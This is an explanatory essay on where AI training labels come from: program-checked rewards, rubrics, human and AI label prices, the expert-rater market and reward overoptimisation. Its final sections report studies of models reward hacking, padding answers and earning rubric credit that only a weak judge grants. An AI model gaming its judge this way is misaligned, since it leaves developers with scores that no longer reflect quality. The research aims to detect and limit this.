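### Rewards from a program

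For mathematics and code, developers could dispense with judges. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only verifiable rewards:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the correct answer. For a programming problem, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward checked that the model had placed its reasoning between the required markers, and neither reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

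The model answered each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73, so the algorithm makes it more likely, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58, so the algorithm makes it less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

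Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the programs scored about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to solving 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek had skipped the usual first stage of imitating human solutions because it thought human ways of reasoning might hold the model back.

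DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models in reasoning tasks because it had seen models trained at this scale exploit the reward model's errors, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The automatic checks it used instead were the cheapest form of oversight and also more accurate within their narrow scope, so R1-Zero is a poor example of worse labels displacing better ones.

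R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because the rules rewarded correct answers in any language. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek began training with several thousand examples of more readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

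DeepSeek also trained R1 on requests with no checkable answer, and it used reward models for these. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it had its own DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, then averaged the results. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers. Random ordering and length balancing address known biases toward an answer's position and length, but repeating the comparison with the same model doesn't address biases that DeepSeek had not thought of. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

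DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that training with them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer that a program could check for. In late 2024 and 2025, developers began using rubrics to bring some of the precision of verifiable rewards to these requests. A rubric divides the vague question of whether an answer is good into smaller questions that an AI judge can answer more reliably.

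Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request from a museum curator, who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world. Training on it would work as follows:

1. An AI model writes the rubric for this request, which has ten criteria. Four carry the tag "hard rule".
2. The assistant writes several answers.
3. An AI judge checks each answer against each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weighted results and divides by the maximum.
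5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The table shows how two answers might score if each hard rule is worth three points and every other criterion is worth one. The answers and weights are invented. Answer A names five real artefacts, but two come from the same culture. Answer B names five artefacts from different cultures, but one of the artefacts does not exist, and the judge detects this.

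| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five artefacts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each from a different culture and period | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Historical significance of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mysterious origins of each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A sense of intrigue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear and accurate communication | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No irrelevant detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engaging language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
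| No redundant examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consistent style | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Reward | | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The answer with the invented artefact wins, and it would have received full marks if the judge had not noticed the invention. Accuracy appears only in a criterion about clear communication, and the rubric doesn't require the judge to check that the artefacts exist. A curator would probably have put that check first. Rubrics make the standard explicit, so an expert can find such an omission, but only if someone asks the expert to read the rubric.

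Expert knowledge can also enter the scoring through a reference answer. Lambert quotes a prompt for generating rubrics in biology, physics and chemistry that gives an AI model a question with an ideal answer and asks for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has to make sense to a non-expert with nothing else to consult. If a scientist wrote the ideal answer, that answer can guide the scoring of every attempt at the question, but the judge benefits only from the parts that the rubric includes.

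*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is the simplest kind of rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. A developer can therefore use both in one training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a study in which verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. The survey also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

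### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues based their price comparison on 2023 rates. Reading a Reddit post with two summaries, 304 words in all, would have cost $0.67 through Google's human labelling service. The AI label required an input of 830 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a written explanation of 61. At GPT-4's prices, and with each pair labelled in both orders, that came to

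2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057.

Lambert's 2026 estimates in the table below use GPT-4o, now an old model, for the AI label. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June 2026, according to Natural 20's newsletter post *mythos 5 just got released*. At those prices, the same calculation gives about 2.3 cents per label, or about 12 cents if the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each order of the responses.

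| Source of the label | Price | Labels for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 2023 | $0.67 | 1,500 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 | 17,500 |
| Human, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | 1,000 to under 100 |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | under $0.01 | over 100,000 |
| Fable 5, short explanation | $0.023 | 44,000 |
| Fable 5, long reasoning | $0.12 | 8,600 |

The price advantage of AI labels therefore depends on how much reasoning the AI judge does. With long reasoning, a Fable 5 label costs about a ninth as much as the cheapest human label, which is a smaller gap than in 2023. With only a short explanation, it costs about a forty-fourth as much. A developer could spend the savings from automation on better judgements instead of more of them.

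These prices exclude the cost of setting up the labelling and training the raters. Lambert expects the gap to widen, because human labour costs roughly the same from year to year while AI models become better and cheaper.

AI labels cost less than human labels, but the two have different flaws, according to Lambert. Human labels are noisy and take more work to collect and filter, but afterwards they provide a very reliable signal. AI labels are easier to start with, but their systematic biases can have unintended effects on the trained model.

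When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position again 18% of the time, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so 56% of the time, nearly always choosing the second. Labelling each pair in both orders cancels this bias, because the developer knows about it and can reverse its direction.

Asking the AI judge repeatedly did not fix the remaining errors. Pooling human raters had helped Stiennon and colleagues, but when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 AI judgements per pair, each with its own written reasoning, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. To vary the reasoning, they had to make the model's output more random, which may have lowered its quality. Even so, a developer who wants better AI labels will probably gain more from a better judge or prompt than from asking the same judge again.

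### What laboratories disclose

Lambert divides the training that now follows pretraining into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The labels can come from people, AI models or programs, and companies combine these sources differently. NVIDIA, for example, has trained Nemotron models with both AI feedback and human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI.

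Some developers now use AI feedback on every token. In a method called on-policy distillation, the model in training writes an answer, and a teacher model indicates how likely it would have been to write each token:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the reward is about +1.6. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −1.6. Because this method scores each token, it provides hundreds or thousands of judgements per answer, compared with one from a preference. Companies can use it to combine specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code, into one general model.

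The software company Cursor used a related method for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge searched the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted hints where it found them. The model then learned to write, without the hints, what it would have written with them. Cursor combined this with other training signals, such as whether the code was correct.

OpenAI has also used written principles in training. Lambert reports that it trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its safety policies as they reason, and that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the constitution.

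It is harder to establish how much weight a company gives to each source. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant that behaves in line with the constitution, and crowd workers help by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore still used human preferences more than three years after *Constitutional AI*. But the card's passage on training does not identify the reward signals or give the proportion of human to AI labels.

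Later cards are long but cover the subject only briefly. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, has 319 pages (Willison, 2026), less than one of which covers training data and process. The training data it lists includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also has less than a page on training data and process. By contrast, DeepSeek gave the number of preference pairs, the model that labelled them, and the step at which they entered training.

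## Have human raters in fact been displaced?

Developers disclose little about what share of their labels comes from people, but more is known about what they buy. In 2025 and 2026 they spent heavily on human experts, and much of that money paid for writing the tasks and criteria that AI judges and programs then apply.

### What developers buy

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers and sell their work to AI developers. The best figures are for Mercor, because the news site The Information obtained one of its financial documents. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the document, reporting that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of this, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor's customers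 include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which implies payments of about $3.7 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives a similar figure from the company: more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors, an average of about $133 each. Some earn far more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates, but they are clearly exceptions.

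The suppliers' own descriptions of their workforces are less informative. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. The network is over 160 times as large as the number of contractors in the New York Times article, so most of its members are probably not working for Mercor at any given time. Scale AI similarly claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

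OpenAI expected its annual spending on training data to fall from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade, according to internal documents described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The forecast is probably old, because it put OpenAI's total losses from 2023 to 2028 at $44 billion, whereas Muppidi, in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*, reports a much larger cash requirement. Mercor alone has since earned more than $500 million from model developers in six months, although that money came from several companies.

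Developers also still pay people to rate ordinary answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, found that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, then rating and criticising the replies. Their instructions included making ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

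### From ratings to criteria

Human raters' work has changed. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, Katya, had lost content marketing work to AI. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

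According to Dzieza, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics for work that no automatic test can judge, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. The same supply chain includes several other jobs:

- Some workers grade other people's rubrics, or use them to grade a chatbot's answers.
- Some write out the reasoning behind a model answer, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.
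- Some write "stumpers", which are requests that current models fail.
- Teams of professionals act out a company's work, producing a hundred or more documents about, for example, a fictional mining firm that may enter the data centre business. Another team uses the documents to set tasks for a model.

Only part of this expert data is oversight. A rubric determines how an output will be judged, and a reference answer can do the same, but a question written to stump the model or a fictional budget is material for the model to work on. Spending on expert data therefore overstates spending on human judgement, and the available accounts do not separate oversight from task material. Some of the rubrics are used to evaluate models rather than train them.

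Prices also reflect the change. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the Chinese market, sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of work. Both prices are far above Lambert's estimate for a single human preference. Developers will evidently pay a lot for a single record if it captures something they cannot generate themselves.

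### Paying for people and receiving AI feedback

Developers that pay for human labels may get AI-generated ones instead. A second 404 Media investigation, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that this happened "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people.

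An internal document tells reviewers how to catch contractors who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate. They look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly, and they must not tell suspects what gave them away. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

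These rules suggest that OpenAI considers human judgement worth paying extra for. Its own models could produce labels at a fraction of the price, and checking thousands of people for hidden AI use adds to the cost. But the rules don't establish that human labels are more accurate, since any buyer would object to paying human rates for something it could produce more cheaply itself, and Mercor has to protect the reputation of the product it sells. The evidence also comes from a handful of anonymous contractors and some documents, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

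The most careful estimates come from crowd work in 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. The researchers also trained a classifier on human summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It distinguished the two with 99% accuracy on held-out examples.

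The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It marked 21 of them, or 46%, as more likely than not to be AI-written. With a threshold of 98% probability, it still marked 15, or 33%. Records of the workers' typing supported the result, since the classifier marked as human all five summaries that were typed without any pasting. However, the sample is small, so the margin of error is wide, running from 20% to 45% for the stricter estimate.

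*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, produced similar figures. The researchers gave the task to 168 people on Prolific, a site for research participants, and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 more people. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when they asked people directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy the text. Asking people afterwards was a poor check, because only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

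Using AI did not make the summaries worse on average. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the important keywords in the abstract, compared with 31% for the human ones. But they were much more alike. This similarity can be more damaging than low quality for a developer who collects several opinions on each item, because raters who consult the same chatbot will make the same mistakes.

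Suppose a third of raters secretly copy their answers from one chatbot, and a developer takes the majority vote of three. The probability that at least two of the three are copying is

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 26%.

In roughly a quarter of cases, then, the chatbot decides the vote alone. The developer has paid three people and received one AI label.

The 2023 percentages don't carry over directly to expert raters in 2026. Mercor monitors its contractors' computers, whereas the crowd workers in the basic versions of the experiments had no instructions about AI. Choosing the better of two answers also takes only a moment, so a chatbot saves a rater less time than it saves someone writing a summary. But rubrics, model answers and written criticism are all writing tasks, so developers have given people more reason to use AI by moving them from ratings to criteria.

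Time pressure adds to the temptation to use AI. One retail specialist in Dzieza's article had her time limit for each stumper cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her request so that they would fail it. If the text seemed AI-written, she had another chatbot make it sound more human, so reviewers relying on their list of telltale signs would probably not catch her.

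Human labels can be weak even when raters don't use AI. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices only add noise, but a rater who always picks the worse answer cancels out a rater who always picks the better one.

### More spending on people, fewer human labels

Developers may be replacing people in oversight, and the current boom in this market may be a last round of purchases before AI models can do the remaining work. Alternatively, cheap judging may have made good criteria more valuable, because developers can now apply each criterion thousands of times. Spending on people can then rise while their share of the labels falls.

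A simple example shows how the second outcome is possible. In their Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 human comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored a million summaries. At $1 per comparison, the human work would cost $65,000 today. Suppose a developer instead pays experts to write 1,000 rubrics, each for a different request, and an AI judge grades a million attempts during training, 1,000 for each request. If each rubric takes four hours at $100 an hour, the experts earn $400,000.

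| Method of scoring a million outputs | Human work | Paid to people | Outputs or pairs that people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons and a reward model | 65,000 comparisons at $1 | $65,000 | 65,000 |
| Expert rubrics and an AI judge | 1,000 rubrics at $400 | $400,000 | 0 |
| AI-written rubrics that experts check | 1,000 checks at $25 | $25,000 | 0 |

With expert rubrics, people receive six times as much money as with the first method, but they judge none of the outputs. At Claude Fable 5's prices, the AI judge's million grades would cost about $23,000 with short explanations or $120,000 with long reasoning, so experts account for 77% to 95% of the total cost. The sixfold difference depends on the price of a label. If each human comparison cost $10, people would receive $650,000 with the first method, and switching to rubrics would reduce their income.

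A careless expert rubric also affects 1,000 grades, whereas a careless comparison is only one error among 65,000. If one rubric in 20 omits an important check, the judge will grade 50,000 outputs without it. This makes more careful human work worth paying for, but someone still has to check graded outputs to see whether the judge applies the criteria as the expert intended.

The last row of the table distinguishes between the two interpretations. AI models already write rubrics, including the one for the museum curator that Lambert reproduces. If developers find these as good as expert ones after a brief check, spending on rubrics will move from people to AI, as rating did. If they keep paying experts when free alternatives exist, the experts must be adding something developers can measure.

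If expert work is scarce and valuable, it should command higher pay and longer deadlines. There are signs of this at the top of the market, but nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed reported lower pay and tighter deadlines as projects went on. Katya's third project closely resembled her first, except that she also had to defeat the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. A weak job market for graduates may explain much of this, since it gives the data companies plenty of replacements. Low pay still weakens the idea that developers treat every expert as scarce, but it doesn't prove that the experts' judgements are worth little.

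In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza expects any particular job to last only until AI models can imitate it, even if the total number of people doing data work keeps rising. Mercor's plans are compatible with this. According to 茄子, the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 now, but their total income would still grow if Mercor's revenue increased by more than about half.

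So far, cheaper oversight has displaced human raters in the number of labels but not in spending. Programs and AI models produce most of the labels in the training runs that developers have described, but sales of human expertise are growing quickly. Developers still seem to believe that people know things about good work that their models do not.

### Pressures other than price

Even if human and AI labels cost the same, developers would have reasons to prefer AI labels. The most obvious is speed, because late labels are less useful once the model in training has changed. Experts are slow, but they can partly make up for it by writing rubrics before training begins. Slowness is therefore a much greater disadvantage for people who rate individual outputs than for those who set the criteria.

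AI judges are also available at any hour. Data companies try to match this by keeping large numbers of people on call. Katya received one offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Other workers waited months between projects. A developer can get human labels quickly this way, but tired people racing each other are unlikely to provide the careful judgement that justified their higher price.

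Secrecy is another reason to use AI judges, since a developer can run its own model without showing anything to outsiders. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a security breach in 2026. Users face a similar risk when people review real conversations. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before contractors see a chat, but told Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

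To limit leaks, data companies use code names and refer to the developer only as "the client". Many workers do not know which system they are training or what it is for. That probably makes their labels worse, because it is hard to judge what users want from a product without knowing who the users are.

A developer that fears falling behind has a reason to buy human expertise its rivals lack, and Mercor now hopes to sell to Chinese developers as well, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But competition also encourages developers to buy environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to use. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, since a program can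 often check whether an agent completed its task.

Buyers have also become more demanding. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on each dataset by comparing models trained with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. This is sensible, given that some suppliers reportedly pay experts to vouch for AI-generated data. But expert data will look like a waste of money if the developer's tests don't detect the flaws it corrects.

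## What happens when a model is trained hard against a weak judge?

A judge that is right about almost every answer an assistant normally writes can still be a poor guide for training. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. The harder a developer trains the assistant, the more of these answers it finds.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The assistant writes n answers, and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the judge score it above every honest answer, and the judge ranks all other answers correctly. The program then keeps a trick answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

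| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is a trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A developer who tested this judge on ordinary answers would find one mistake in 1,000. Reinforcement learning can exploit the mistake faster than best-of-n sampling, because each time the assistant stumbles on the trick, training makes it more likely to use it again. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls, and reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend.

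### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large, 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised an assistant against each small model, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

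To measure how far an assistant had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is the quantity that the drift penalty in RLHF holds down:

KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the optimised assistant's answers.

It is zero for an unchanged assistant and grows as the assistant's answers become less typical of the starting model. Writing d for the square root of KL, the team found that the gain in gold score, R, followed two curves:

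best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much the assistant gains at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. The team chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for invented parameter values, with α = 0.5 and two choices of β. A gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

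| Distance d | KL | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 for the first value of β and 6.4 for the second. In the experiments, a larger reward model had almost no effect on α in reinforcement learning but lowered β, so the last column shows the effect a better judge would have. With the better judge, the peak comes later and is about a quarter higher, but quality still falls afterwards. The small reward model's score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the fall.

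More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, but above that, each increase in new comparisons improved the results. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it at all. A larger assistant started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

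Random noise alone would not produce such a fall. If the judge's errors are independent of quality, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

With equal variances, half of every point gained is real improvement. More noise shrinks that improvement but never makes it negative, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

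The gold model was not a perfect judge either. One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? When a small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one, so it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged.

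### Limits, extra labels and fresh labels

As a precaution, developers can limit how far training moves the assistant from its starting point. In the OpenAI experiments, a penalty on drift worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful, and DeepSeek did something similar when it used learned rewards for only the last 400 steps of training R1. But to know when to stop, the developer has to find where the gold score peaks, which requires a better judge than the one used in training.

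Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Some methods train an assistant directly on preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

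Collecting more labels raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the best gain that a developer can achieve:

best gain ∝ √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Leaving constants aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the peak by a factor of √2, or 41%. The formula also suggests how to set the limit on drift, which should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

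The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, though a curve in plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models. The same pattern appeared when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per question instead of training an assistant. Their labels also had no systematic bias relative to the 70-billion-parameter model, so the formula probably predicts better results than a developer would get from buying biased labels in bulk.

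Fresh labels look much more promising on paper. Suppose a developer divides training into k stages and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one. If every new reward model is as good as the last and the distances simply add up, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 12, four stages would raise the gain from 0.04 to about 3.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and expected the formula to fail if the stages became too short. The formula also assumes that the new labels come from the gold model. If they come from a biased AI judge instead, the reward model will keep reproducing the judge's bias even when it is up to date.

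### Position, length and polish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the biases of AI judges. On ordinary comparisons, GPT-4, the best judge, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

A harder test swapped the order of two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and an early version of Claude 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Some of the pairs were so alike that people might not have been able to choose between them either, so these figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary pairs.

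To test for a bias towards length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded answer better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly. It saw pairs of answers to ten problems, each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It made this mistake even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

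Position and length matter differently in training. An assistant does not control the order in which a judge reads two answers, so it cannot learn to exploit a preference for the first. It does control how much it writes. The same goes for style. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that AI judges of code gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further biases, including a liking for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own quality. It treats a judge's score as a sum:

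score = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking happens when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures it by how much the gap grows between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, because a fixed leniency in either judge cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

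Rubrics are meant to make AI judges harder to mislead by giving them small, specific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap and fairly weak. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is considerably more expensive to run. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel outside training.

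Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. The researchers then checked the model every 25 steps and calculated

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria,

with each criterion counted according to its weight in the rubric.

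| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, about two-thirds or more of the new credits it gave the model were mistakes. These estimates are cautious because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

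A separate medical test, HealthBench, confirmed that quality had suffered. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the last check, when it scored 0.316. The decline did not show in the weak judge's own scores, which were highest at or near the end of training.

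This is the clearest experimental support so far for the worry behind the displacement claim. The two judges differed by only 9 to 16 percentage points in accuracy on ordinary answers, but one led to a lasting improvement and the other to a partial relapse. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that cheap judges remain common partly because strong ones cost more.

The weak AI judge scored each new answer as the model wrote it, so its labels were never out of date, but the model still learned to satisfy criteria in ways that only that judge accepted. For instance, the judge accepted answers that supplied only one of the two things a criterion required, or gave credit for claims that the answers only implied. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

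The study used the model's own probabilities to measure how closely the model's normal answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the true peak. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could stop training at roughly the right time without paying for a panel of strong judges throughout.

However, a strong judge cannot make up for a bad rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria required some piece of information to be present, and the easiest way to satisfy them was to say more.

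*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a starker case in medical consultations, where training on a rubric raised the score for covering required content by five points but lowered the score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different companies compared the answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. The measured loss was smaller with a judge related to the one used in training, so a developer who tests with a similar judge will underestimate the damage.

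The total score can also hide trade-offs between criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) divided rubrics into separate aspects of quality and found that some systematically got worse as the total rose. Training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. Accuracy could easily decline in this way under the museum curator's rubric, which included it only in a criterion about clear communication.

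*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training begins, because most other remedies act during training and leave the rubrics' faults in place. Experts are well suited to this work, which helps explain why developers pay them to write criteria.

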